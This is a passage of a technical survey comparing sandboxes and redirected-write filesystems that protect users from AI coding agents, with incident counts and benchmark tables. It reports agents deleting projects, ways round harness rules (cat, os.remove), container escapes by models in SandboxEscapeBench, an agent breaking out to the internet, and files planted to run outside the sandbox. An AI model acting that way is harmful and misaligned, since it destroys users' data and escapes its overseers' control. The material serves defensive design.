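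These shares are based on what people report, which may differ from what agents usually do. Nobody counted the sessions that went well. Permanent loss is probably overrepresented, because a user is more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file that took a minute to restore. Users can't report leaks they never notice, so unnoticed harm is probably undercounted, and the cases in that group came from security researchers. Claude Code's 97 reports may also reflect its number of users and its public issue tracker more than its behaviour.

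The causes are more useful for designing a sandbox, and a report could have several. The *harness*, the program that carries out the model's requests, contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168, and the user's approval to 105. In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not shell commands, so an agent blocked from reading a file with the built-in tool could read it with `cat`. In 52, the harness checked the text of a command, which is a poor guide to its effects. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` does not stop Python's `os.remove`.

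Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some sandboxes blocked builds and test suites, which led users to turn them off. Active sandboxes still let agents delete any file inside them. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Approval prompts also worked badly. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

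YoloFS shows what each command changed, lets the agent or user undo it, and blocks sensitive reads before they happen. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the filesystem should do this because every file operation passes through it, regardless of the command.

### A tree, a file store and a journal

YoloFS runs in the kernel, on top of the computer's entire root filesystem. A program called `yolo` starts each of the agent's commands in a mount namespace where YoloFS is the root. YoloFS therefore captures changes to both the project and `/home/ana/photos`, unlike AgentFS or jai's casual mode.

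Hooks in Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI send the agent's commands through `yolo`. Edits that a harness makes with its own tools may bypass these hooks, unless the user starts the whole agent inside YoloFS.

YoloFS keeps captured changes in three places:

| Part | Location | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Override tree | Kernel memory | For each changed path, a reference to a staged file, to a place in the base files, or to nothing |
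| File store | A folder on disk | The contents of new and changed files, under numbers instead of names |
| Journal | A file on disk | A record of each change to the tree |

A *staged file* is a captured version that the user has not yet committed. A reference to nothing serves as a whiteout. Only the tree is in RAM, so a large edit uses disk space instead of memory.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with six system calls on a folder `a`, which contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`:

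| Call | Journal record | Override tree | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | empty | `a/x`, `a/y`, `a/z` |
| Open `a/x` and empty it | Stage | `a/x` → staged file 1 | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| Write to `a/x` | none | unchanged | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| Delete `a/y` | Delete | `a/x` → staged file 1; `a/y` → nothing | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename | `a/x` → nothing; `a/y` → staged file 1 | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
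| Create the folder `c` | Stage | As before, plus `c` → staged folder 2 | `a/y` (new text), `a/z`, `c` |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | Rename | `a` → nothing; `c` → staged folder 2; `c/b` → base folder `a`; `c/b/x` → nothing; `c/b/y` → staged file 1 | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

The file `z` never gets its own entry. When the agent opens `c/b/z`, YoloFS resolves `c/b` to the base folder `a` and reads the real `a/z`. Renaming the folder adds only one record to the journal, even if `z` is a 3 GB video. By default, overlayfs has to copy a renamed file because its writable layer mirrors the folder structure, whereas YoloFS stores contents and paths separately.

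This saves nothing when a program edits a file, because YoloFS then copies the whole base file, as overlayfs does. When a program empties a file before writing to it, neither filesystem copies the old contents. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* wrongly claims another advantage here, saying that overlayfs copies the contents before discarding them.

At the end of a session, Ana runs `yolo review` to see which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. She can then commit the changes, discard them, or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit or discard them itself, because the kernel recognises the agent's processes by their root filesystem and refuses such requests from them.

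A commit applies the final state of the tree to the real files. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, moving either one directly would overwrite the other, so `yolo` first moves them to temporary names.

Zhong and colleagues leave conflict resolution to other systems, so if Ana edits a file that the agent has also changed, a commit may overwrite her version. Alcatraz's check was designed to prevent such overwrites.

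After a crash, the staged files and journal are still on disk. At the next mount, `yolo` replays the journal to rebuild the tree, and the session can continue.

### A snapshot after every command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command. If it kept only the latest state and an agent's twentieth command deleted the source code, the user would have to discard the work of the previous nineteen commands to undo the deletion.

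To do this, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and increases a counter called the *generation*. Each staged file carries the generation in which YoloFS created it. If a later command opens the file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old version.

The records between two markers contain the changes from one command. Each record stores what the path referred to before the change, so YoloFS can distinguish a new file from an edited one without replaying the whole session. After the command, the agent receives a list of these changes and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

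To return, `yolo` replays the relevant parts of the journal, rebuilds the tree and passes it to the kernel. Many filesystems with snapshots erase everything after the restored one, but YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which the agent changes its mind twice. Each segment of the journal has the number of the marker that begins it:

| Marker | Event | Segments in the current state |
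|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes a snapshot | 0 |
| 2 | It discovers a mistake and returns to marker 1 | 0 |
| 3 | It decides that returning was the mistake and goes to marker 2 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | It takes another snapshot | 0, 1, 3 |

Segment 2 no longer affects the files, but Ana can still inspect it.

The kernel holds only the current tree, so file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. But disk use can grow quickly. If ten commands each add a line to a 2 GB log, the store ends up with ten versions of it, or 20 GB.

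### Reads that nobody can undo

Discarding changes can't undo a leak, so YoloFS has to stop a sensitive read before it happens.

Zhong and colleagues use the example of `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a project in the language Rust. One of the project's dependencies is malicious, and its build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. By default, YoloFS asks before a command accesses the home directory:

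1. The build script tries to open the key.
2. YoloFS looks up the rule for the path and finds that it must ask.
3. It pauses the thread that made the request and sends the path, the operation and the program's name to `yolo`.
4. The user denies the request, and the script gets an error. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS also denies it.
5. After the command, the agent sees the denied read along with the changed files. It can then return to the previous snapshot and try another dependency.

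Each path can have one of five rules. Ana might set them like this:

| Path | Rule | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana` | `ask` | Waits for Ana | Waits for Ana |
| `/home/ana/shop` | `allow` | Allowed | Staged |
| `/home/ana/shop/.env` | `deny` | Denied | Denied |
| `/home/ana/.gitconfig` | `write-ask` | Allowed | Waits for Ana |
| `/usr` | `read-only` | Allowed | Denied |

A rule also covers everything below its path, unless a more specific rule overrides it. The backup file `.netrc~`, which a jai user might forget to mask, falls under `ask` here because it is in the home folder. Without a specific rule for the file, YoloFS therefore prompts the user, whereas jai would leak the file and Sandlock would make the program fail.

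Ana can answer once or save her answer as a rule, and she can tighten or loosen the rules while the agent works. Under Landlock, she would have to restart the process to loosen them.

The main weakness is that a saved rule applies to a path, regardless of which program accesses it. If Ana permanently allows access to her SSH key so that `git push` works, a malicious build script can later read the key without prompting her. The script could also send the key elsewhere, because YoloFS doesn't control the network. It could do the same with passwords in a project folder whose rule is `allow`. Ana can deny access to `.env`, but tests that need the file will then fail.

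### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use the list of changes, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. For example, a formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects, the agent could find the cause by reading one short script. In others, several scripts called each other, or the command was a compiled program without source code.

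The researchers ran each agent in a simulated terminal and answered its permission questions according to a fixed policy. They tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without it. All the versions date from early 2026:

| Set-up | Model | Agent undid the damage | Damage staged for the user | Agent asked first | Damage to real files | Command did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
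| Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Every time, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, so Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

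Claude Code was not told to look for damage when it ran with YoloFS. When a code checker deleted two files, Claude noted that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and returned to the previous snapshot. The comparison with Claude Code alone is convincing because both setups used the same model and the result differed in almost every task.

Claude did not correct the damage in 3 of the 11 tasks, so a user who committed without reviewing the changes would have kept it. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and deleted the original. Another replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults, and the third reset two settings files. Claude saw the changes each time but assumed they were part of the task. A hurried user may well make the same mistake.

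The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted README was easy to spot. A real build can change thousands of files, and an agent might overlook one bad deletion in a long list of changes. Zhong and colleagues tested only one model with YoloFS. They also did not test a version that listed the changes without a way to undo them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the list alone.

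### Interruptions during routine work

A filesystem that asks too many questions would push users back to YOLO mode. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the same five set-ups 112 simple tasks, such as reading, moving or deleting a file inside or outside the project. They counted each time the agent could not continue without the user:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task | Tool calls per task |
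|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved how often Claude Code interrupted the user, without reducing its success. YoloFS did no better than Codex, which also never interrupted the user for work inside the project. Codex needed more tool calls because it tried commands in its sandbox first and often had to repeat them outside.

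A saved answer to a permission prompt is likely to be more useful with YoloFS than with Codex. In one test, Codex wrapped a simple text replacement in a long shell script, then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Accepting would have allowed such edits to any file, whereas a YoloFS rule covers only the chosen path.

The test measured how often agents asked for permission, but not whether people answered well. The researchers' program always allowed the request, and chose to remember the answer if it could. In real use, some requests would come from malicious code, and a user would have to recognise them from a path and a program name.

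### Speed compared with ext4, overlayfs and BranchFS

Zhong and colleagues measured file access on a staged 1 GB file, reading or writing 4 KB at a time. The table gives the difference in speed from ext4 without any added layer:

| Operation | YoloFS | Overlayfs | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in order, from disk | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Read in order, from the memory cache | +1% | −23% | −62% |
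| Write in order | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Read at random, from the memory cache | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Write at random | −1% | −12% | −84% |

The file was already in the writable layer, so these figures exclude the time for the first copy. Overlayfs does only a little extra work on each call, but with such small requests it adds up.

Snapshots made a larger difference. Overlayfs has no built-in snapshots, so the researchers imitated them by adding a layer and remounting each time. This failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the mount command. Creating files and reading unchanged ones also became slower on overlayfs and BranchFS as snapshots accumulated, but not on YoloFS.

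A more realistic test was to build the Linux kernel, apply a series of changes and rebuild it after each one. YoloFS took as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Overlayfs took 18% longer than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build, then failed because of a bug.

YoloFS needs a kernel module to keep its overhead low. Only an administrator can install the module, and a flaw in it could affect the whole machine. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, so it could not have protected Shumer's Mac.

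### BranchFS and DeltaBox: several attempts at one task

BranchFS is slower partly because it uses FUSE, but its branches serve a different purpose, which is to try several solutions at once. A branch can have its own branches, for example for two variants of the same bug fix. To find a file, BranchFS searches the current branch, then each parent branch, and finally the base files, so reading an unchanged file takes longer in a deeply nested branch.

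A successful variant commits its changes to its parent branch, not directly to Ana's project. The parent is read-only while it has branches. *Fork, Explore, Commit* reports that creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, whatever the size of the project, and that committing a small change takes less than a millisecond. Creating a branch is fast because the branch starts empty. The slowdown seen in the kernel build comes later, when programs use the files.

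Restoring earlier files can also leave a running program's memory inconsistent with those files. If an agent has loaded `prices.csv` into a Python session and then restores an older version of the file, the session still holds the newer prices. YoloFS and BranchFS restore only files, while *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) also restores the memory of running programs.

DeltaBox runs the agent in a small virtual machine with a modified overlayfs. At each checkpoint, it freezes the writable layer and adds a new one on top, without unmounting anything. It also makes a paused copy of the agent's process, which shares unchanged memory with the original. To restore a checkpoint, it switches to the old layers and starts a new process from the paused copy. DeltaBox stores its files on XFS, a filesystem that can share parts of a file between versions, so a small edit to a large file copies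 only the changed 4 KB blocks.

On recorded attempts to fix bugs in real projects, DeltaBox took about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and about 2 to return to one. E2B, a sandbox that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to return. DeltaBox's checkpoints don't delay the agent, because they happen while it waits for the language model.

This speed matters for methods that explore many solutions, since each recorded attempt returned to an earlier state about 28 times. It would matter much less to Ana, who might go back once or twice in an afternoon. DeltaBox also doesn't show her what each command changed or prompt her before a program reads a secret.

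Like Sandlock, these systems cannot undo changes on other computers. Zhong and colleagues leave databases and cloud services to other tools. Dong and colleagues explain that DeltaBox can repeat harmless requests, such as package downloads, after it returns to a checkpoint. Database writes require support from the service, which could hold them until the user approves or offer an operation that reverses them.

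## The same program under chroot, containers, overlays and memory filesystems

DeltaBox combines redirected writes with a virtual machine. More often, people isolate programs with tools that have no step for reviewing changes. These tools give a program different files, a separate kernel or fewer permissions, and any changes they let it make to a project usually take effect immediately.

### chroot

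`chroot` is a Unix system call that changes where path lookup starts. If an administrator gives a program the root directory `/srv/jail`, the path `/etc/passwd` leads to `/srv/jail/etc/passwd`. The program's child processes inherit this root. `/srv/jail` must contain every tool and library the program needs, because paths no longer lead to the host's copies.

`chroot` doesn't redirect writes. If the program deletes `/notes.txt`, the kernel deletes the real file `/srv/jail/notes.txt`. According to the Linux manual page *chroot(2)*, the call changes one part of path lookup "and does nothing else", and it is not intended for any security purpose.

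The chroot manual lists several ways out of the new root. File descriptors that were already open still work, and the program's current folder may lie outside the new root. A program with administrator rights can leave, and so can any program if someone moves its current folder out of the new root. A well-written launcher closes inherited descriptors, enters the new root and gives up administrator rights before it starts the program. Even then, the program can use the network and as much memory as the host allows.

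### Containers

Containers also change the root directory, but they isolate much more than path lookup. Velichko's *How Container Filesystem Works* builds a container from ordinary Linux commands and treats the mount namespace as its foundation and the process and network namespaces as secondary. A new mount namespace hides nothing by itself, so a file created on the host also appears inside it. The container therefore switches to its own root filesystem, which usually comes from an *image*, a package of files such as a small Linux system with Python. *Control groups*, another kernel feature, limit memory and processor time.

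Docker adds a writable layer over the read-only image, uses the same copy-up as overlayfs, and deletes the layer along with the container. In an example from Docker's *Storage drivers*, five containers share one 7.75 MB image and use almost no extra space until they write data. When a program in a container modifies the container's system files, the changes therefore go to the writable layer, which is normally on the host's disk.

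Ana's project isn't in the image, so she would normally add it with a bind mount. Docker's *Bind mounts* warns that programs can change and delete host files through such a mount by default, so an `rm -rf` in the mounted project does the same damage as on the host. A read-only mount prevents this, but then the agent can't edit the project.

She could instead copy the project into the container's writable layer. Her original would be safe, but Docker's *Storage* notes that getting data out of this layer is difficult. Docker can also mount a tmpfs in a container, but it starts empty rather than overlaying existing files.

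### gVisor

Programs in an ordinary container make system calls directly to the host's kernel. gVisor puts its own kernel between the two. This kernel runs as an ordinary process and handles the program's system calls. A separate process, the Gofer, controls access to the host's files.

gVisor once kept the container's writable layer in a folder on the host and reached it through the Gofer. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) explains why its developers moved the overlay into the sandbox. The container's changes disappear with it anyway, so there was little point in updating the host each time.

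According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, this overlay covers only the root filesystem by default, so a program can still change the files in a mounted project. The setting `--overlay2=all:memory,size=4g` overlays every mount and keeps the changes in RAM, up to 4 GB. An agent could then delete the whole project inside the sandbox without changing Ana's files.

Keeping some of the changes is harder. gVisor can save a container's changes as a tar file, but its *Rootfs Tar Snapshots* describes this only for the root filesystem. The archive would therefore leave out edits to the mounted project unless Ana first copied the project into the root filesystem.

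### MicroVMs and Docker Sandboxes

A *microVM* is a virtual machine with few features, so it can start quickly. It has its own Linux kernel, and a *hypervisor* on the host provides its virtual hardware.

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to give the agent a project:

| Mode | What the agent edits | When the edits reach Ana's folder |
|---|---|---|
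| Direct mount | The real project | At once |
| Clone | A git clone inside the microVM | When Ana fetches and merges them |
| Mountless | Files inside the microVM | Only if somebody copies them out |

The command `sbx run` uses a direct mount by default. The virtual machine's separate kernel protects the rest of the computer, but Docker acknowledges that a direct mount leaves no boundary around the project itself. A user who expects the virtual machine to protect everything may be surprised to lose a project.

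Clone mode is similar to an overlay. The microVM can read Ana's repository but not write to it, and the agent works on a private copy. Git serves as the commit tool and detects conflicts, so Ana can keep editing her files while the agent works. The agent can still read files that git ignores, such as `.env`, through the read-only mount.

Willison's three sandbox prototypes all use the same protocols, so a user can change the kind of isolation and keep the same agent.

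### Codex and Claude Code restrict writes

Codex leaves the agent in the user's own environment and limits what its commands can do there. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes the default rules for a git project. The sandbox in Claude Code has similar ones, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*:

| | Codex, workspace profile | Claude Code, sandbox on |
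|---|---|---|
| Writes | The project, except `.git` and `.codex` | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, except protected paths |
| Reads | Most files the user can read | Most files the user can read, including `.ssh` |
| Network | Off | Through a proxy whose list of allowed domains starts empty |

Both products allow broad reads. OpenAI says compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from all over the machine, so limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. It also chose not to use containers or virtual machines, because the working environment a developer builds up on a laptop over time takes effort to reproduce elsewhere.

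Neither sandbox captures a change for later review, so if a command deletes `prices.csv`, Ana has to restore it from git or a backup.

Users can also turn these restrictions off. The July deletions happened in Codex's full access mode. OpenAI doesn't allow its own staff to use that mode, only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. It covers shell commands and the processes they start, but the built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks reads of a file only in the sandbox settings, `cat` fails but Claude's own Read tool may still open it. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) and local MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) also run outside the sandbox.

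GitLab uses the same sandbox software for its own coding agents. By default, if the sandbox can't start, the agent runs without it and the log shows a warning. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead.

### Files that run later outside the sandbox

An agent can obey every write restriction and still cause harm later. OpenAI's example is Prettier, a code formatter. A project often has its own copy in `node_modules`, where the agent is allowed to write. If the agent puts malicious code there, the user's editor may run it the next time the user saves a file. The editor is outside the sandbox, so the code runs with the user's full permissions.

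`git status` may not show the change, because projects usually tell git to ignore `node_modules`. Docker warns of the same danger with direct mounts and lists other files to check:

| File | When its code may run |
|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git/hooks` | When the user commits or pushes |
| Build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json` | During a build or installation |
| Editor settings such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | When the user opens the project |
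| Agent settings in `.claude` or `.codex` | When an agent starts or a hook runs |
| Instructions for a build server, such as `.github/workflows` | After the user pushes the project |

Codex makes `.git` and `.codex` read-only, which partly protects two of these groups. It can't make build files read-only, because changing them is a normal part of programming.

With redirected writes, the altered Prettier stays in the writable layer and Ana's editor keeps using the original, unless she commits the whole layer to her real files. The filesystem's list of changes includes files ignored by git, which the usual git commands leave out, but installing one package may add thousands of entries. It would be easier to leave `node_modules` out of the commit, check the list of packages and reinstall them. Docker's clone mode also leaves out `node_modules` by default, since fetching git commits doesn't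 bring ignored files along.

### One script and its changes to files

Suppose an agent generates a script that does eight things in Ana's project, `/home/ana/shop`:

1. Edit `prices.csv`.
2. Append a line to `big.log`, which is 2 GB.
3. Rename the folder `reports` to `archive`.
4. Delete `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg`.
5. Read the passwords in `/home/ana/.netrc`.
6. Start the compiler `gcc`, which writes a program to the project folder.
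7. Send `prices.csv` to another computer.
8. Write 10 MB files to the project until something fails.

The script is written in whatever language each sandbox runs, and `gcc` is installed in every sandbox that can run it. "Captured" means the change goes to a writable layer or private copy, and "real" means the action reaches the host's files or the network. "Depends" means the result varies with the settings or Ana's answer.

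| Set-up | Edit | Append to log | Rename folder | Delete photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chroot, project mounted | Real | Real | Real | Blocked |
| Docker container, project mounted | Real | Real | Real | Blocked |
| gVisor with `all:memory`, 4 GB limit | Captured | Captured | Captured | Blocked |
| Docker Sandboxes, direct mount | Real | Real | Real | Blocked |
| Docker Sandboxes, clone mode | Captured | Depends | Captured | Blocked |
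| Codex, workspace profile | Real | Real | Real | Blocked |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Real | Real | Real | Blocked |
| Alcatraz | Captured | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| just-bash with `OverlayFs` | Captured | Blocked | Captured | Blocked |
| Harn 0.8.98, overlay on project | Captured | Captured | Blocked | Real |
| pyfakefs, writable project mapped in | Captured | Captured | Captured | Blocked |
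| Pyodide in a browser, project copied in | Captured | Depends | Captured | Blocked |
| overlayfs on a 4 GB tmpfs, over project only | Captured | Captured | Captured | Real |
| jai, casual mode | Real | Real | Real | Captured |
| AgentFS | Captured | Captured | Captured | Blocked |
| Sandlock with `--dry-run` | Captured | Captured | Captured | Blocked |
| YoloFS, with the rules shown earlier | Captured | Captured | Captured | Depends |

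The results for the photo vary most. Harn and the hand-made overlay cover only the project, so the script deletes the real photo under both, although Harn's separate permission check may refuse the path. jai's overlay covers the photo but not the project, so the real photo survives. YoloFS prompts Ana first.

A "Blocked" result also has different causes. In a container, the photo's path doesn't exist. In Codex, the path exists but the kernel refuses the deletion, and the agent may then ask Ana to approve running the command outside the sandbox. If she agrees, the command deletes the photo. Under chroot, the deletion is blocked only if the script doesn't use one of the escape methods listed in the manual.

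A direct mount in Docker Sandboxes also lets the agent change the contents of a file elsewhere on the host if a file in the project is a hard link to it. Docker's path rules don't block this, because the path itself is allowed.

The append fails in just-bash because its overlay by default doesn't read files larger than 10 MB from disk. In clone mode, if git ignores `big.log`, the clone doesn't contain it, so the script creates a new file with a single line. The command succeeds, so the agent may not realise that the old log is missing.

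Harn's overlay can't rename folders. The overlayfs result assumes that the script uses `mv`. Sandlock's row applies only to a dry run; by default, Sandlock commits changes after a successful run.

### Secrets, child processes, the network and storage

| Set-up | Read passwords | Run `gcc` | Send file | Fill storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chroot | Blocked | Real | Real | Real |
| Docker container | Blocked | Real | Real | Real |
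| gVisor | Blocked | Captured | Real | Captured in RAM |
| Docker Sandboxes, direct mount | Blocked | Real | Depends | Real |
| Docker Sandboxes, clone mode | Blocked | Captured | Depends | Captured on disk |
| Codex | Real | Real | Blocked | Real |
| Claude Code | Real | Real | Depends | Real |
| Alcatraz | Real | Captured | Depends | Captured on disk |
| just-bash | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Captured in RAM |
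| Harn | Real | Real | Depends | Captured in RAM |
| pyfakefs | Blocked | Depends | Real | Captured in RAM |
| Pyodide | Blocked | Blocked | Depends | Captured in RAM |
| overlayfs | Real | Captured | Real | Captured in RAM |
| jai | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| AgentFS | Real | Captured | Real | Captured on disk |
| Sandlock | Blocked | Captured | Blocked | Captured on disk or in RAM |
| YoloFS | Depends | Captured | Real | Captured on disk |

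Codex lets the script read the passwords but not send them. This is safer than jai's casual mode, which allows both. But as with just-bash, the script can still print the passwords for the language model to read.

A container hides `.netrc` because nobody copied it in, but it doesn't protect passwords the agent needs for its work. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with too many permissions still has every key it was given, even in a microVM. Nono, an open-source sandbox built on Landlock and its macOS counterpart Seatbelt, therefore gives each tool a placeholder key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key into approved requests.

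Docker Sandboxes use a similar proxy for AI service keys. But they also forward the host's SSH agent, a program that signs in to other computers with the user's private keys. The sandboxed agent can't read those keys but can use them through the SSH agent, so Ana should turn forwarding off if the sandboxed agent doesn't need it.

Neither Harn's overlay nor pyfakefs covers child processes, so in Harn `gcc` works on the real files. Under pyfakefs, the result depends on whether the test pauses the replacements.

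Captured files also use up the host's storage. Deleting the container or database frees the space, but until then a full disk affects Ana's other programs. In this example, gVisor and the overlay on tmpfs limit the total size of captured files to 4 GB, while just-bash doesn't limit it.

just-bash, Pyodide, Sandlock and Docker's clone mode have no "real" result in either table. Of these, only Sandlock and clone mode can run the compiler. Sandlock also blocks the network by default, but its host kernel remains exposed to flaws that a microVM would help contain.

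In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported on tests of four sandboxes, including Claude Code's sandbox, Nono and a Docker container, against six kinds of attack. None blocked everything, but all were better than running the agent without a sandbox. TNG had developed two of the four.

### Start-up time, memory and review

Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for several kinds of sandbox. The other columns compare which programs each can run and how Ana would review changes:

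| Sandbox | Start-up | Programs | Review of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | The host's Linux programs | A list of changed files from a dry run |
| firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | The host's Linux programs | By hand, if Ana has kept the writable layer |
| Firecracker, a microVM | 100 ms | Linux programs in the image | Depends on the tool around it |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Most Linux programs in the image | A tar file of changes to the root filesystem |
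| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | Linux programs in the image | Git, for a mounted project |

The microVM starts faster than the Docker container here, so not all virtual machines are slow to start. Fedora Magazine reports longer start times for microVMs, in the hundreds of milliseconds. just-bash doesn't need to start a process if the application using it is already running.

Preparing the files can take far longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for agents, reports a container that took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking one custom layer of its image took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and loading three Python packages took 2.1. Putting every package into a single large image was also slow.

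Agents make this harder because nobody knows in advance what they will need. In 30.8% of one group of sessions the paper analysed, agents asked for new packages after their first turn. *Readie* addresses this by restoring a container from a memory snapshot with common packages already loaded.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a way to train software agents without containers. Preparing an environment took 23.62 seconds on average, about a quarter of the time with containers, and storing the environments took 13.5 GB, about 5% of the space containers needed. Most of the remaining time was spent reading and writing files. jai and YoloFS avoid much of this preparation because their base files are the user's own system, with its tools already installed.

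In-process sandboxes have their clearest advantage in memory use. Rivet's *You Probably Don't Need an Expensive Sandbox for Coding Agents* estimates that a basic shell in WebAssembly needs about 22 MB, compared with 1 GiB for the smallest sandbox from Daytona, a hosting service. Rivet calls this a 47-fold difference. But this compares the memory a small shell uses with the memory a customer reserves, and a compiler needs much more than 22 MB wherever it runs. Fedora Magazine's microVM for Claude Code gets 4 GB, and the article warns that the default is too small.

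Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, informally surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The survey drew on the researcher's contacts and fellow students, so the true share could be quite different. People reported problems such as sharing files with the sandbox and setting up their tools again.

### The case for in-process sandboxes

Rivet's agentOS imitates Linux inside an application, using commands compiled to WebAssembly. Rivet says coding agents "need Linux, not a heavy sandbox". An agent that calls `grep` needs the right output but doesn't need the kernel that `grep` normally runs on. The application can run the agent in its existing backend, without a separate service to rent, pause and restart.

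Rivet also argues that this is more secure because the application controls every file operation and network request. The application can limit which sites an agent contacts and how much data the agent sends. Rivet says most ordinary sandboxes leave the customer to add such rules afterwards.

This control is useful, but it isn't specific to in-process designs. Docker Sandboxes also check outgoing connections against a policy, and Sandlock can restrict single web requests. Rivet says little about what happens if a flaw lets code escape from the WebAssembly runtime into the application, beyond comparing its security model with those of Cloudflare Workers and the Chromium browser.

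Rivet accepts that some tasks need a full sandbox, such as running Docker, using graphics processors or running programs that have no WebAssembly version. It suggests keeping the agent in the lightweight environment and starting a virtual machine only for these tasks. The savings depend on how often such tasks come up. An agent that mainly searches documents may never need the virtual machine, but one that builds and tests a C program would need it almost constantly.

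### The case for a separate kernel

Prasakis assumes the opposite, that the agent is the adversary and may fully control its sandbox. In a microVM, the agent can attack a small Linux kernel that is separate from the host's. To harm the host, it must also escape the program that runs the virtual machine. Amazon relies on this boundary to keep its cloud customers apart.

Docker's president, Mark Cavage, makes a more practical argument in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*. Containers are designed for developers to build an image and leave it unchanged while it runs, but an agent immediately tries to install packages, change files and start databases. Cavage says agents therefore need a larger boundary than the "process jail" of an ordinary container.

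Alex Zenla, founder of the security company Edera, is concerned with agents that try to escape. In LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, Zenla cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test of nine language models in 18 container escape scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. When the set-up contained a common mistake, such as giving the container access to Docker's control socket, the leading models always escaped. Those models are now more than a generation old, and current ones are probably better at escaping.

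Docker and Edera both sell the stronger isolation they recommend, but the escape results are still evidence against running hostile code in a container. However, the perfect scores came from configurations that an administrator could fix without a new kernel.

A separate kernel also doesn't make network access safe. Prasakis mentions an OpenAI agent that used a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox, reach the internet and break into the AI company Hugging Face. Fedora Magazine recommends microVMs for coding agents, but advises a full virtual machine or a cloud computer for software that might be dangerous.

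A microVM with a direct mount would contain a kernel attack, but a mistaken command could still delete Ana's project. just-bash would protect the project from that command, but a flaw in just-bash could expose the application. She can get both protections by running an overlay inside a microVM, as DeltaBox does, or by using clone mode.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

The AI Red Team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which tests systems by attacking them, published its advice in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Its main concern is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a code repository. The team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more:

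| Control | Status | Supplied by redirected writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known places | Mandatory | No |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Until a commit, where the overlay covers them |
| Block writes to agent configuration files | Mandatory | Until a commit, where the overlay covers them |
| Prevent reads outside the workspace | Recommended | No |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | No |
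| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | No |
| Ask the user about every exception, each time | Recommended | No |
| Insert secrets from outside instead of sharing them | Recommended | No |
| Clear out old code and secrets from the sandbox | Recommended | Partly, by discarding the layer |

Several tools, including Sandlock and just-bash, supply some of these controls by other means.

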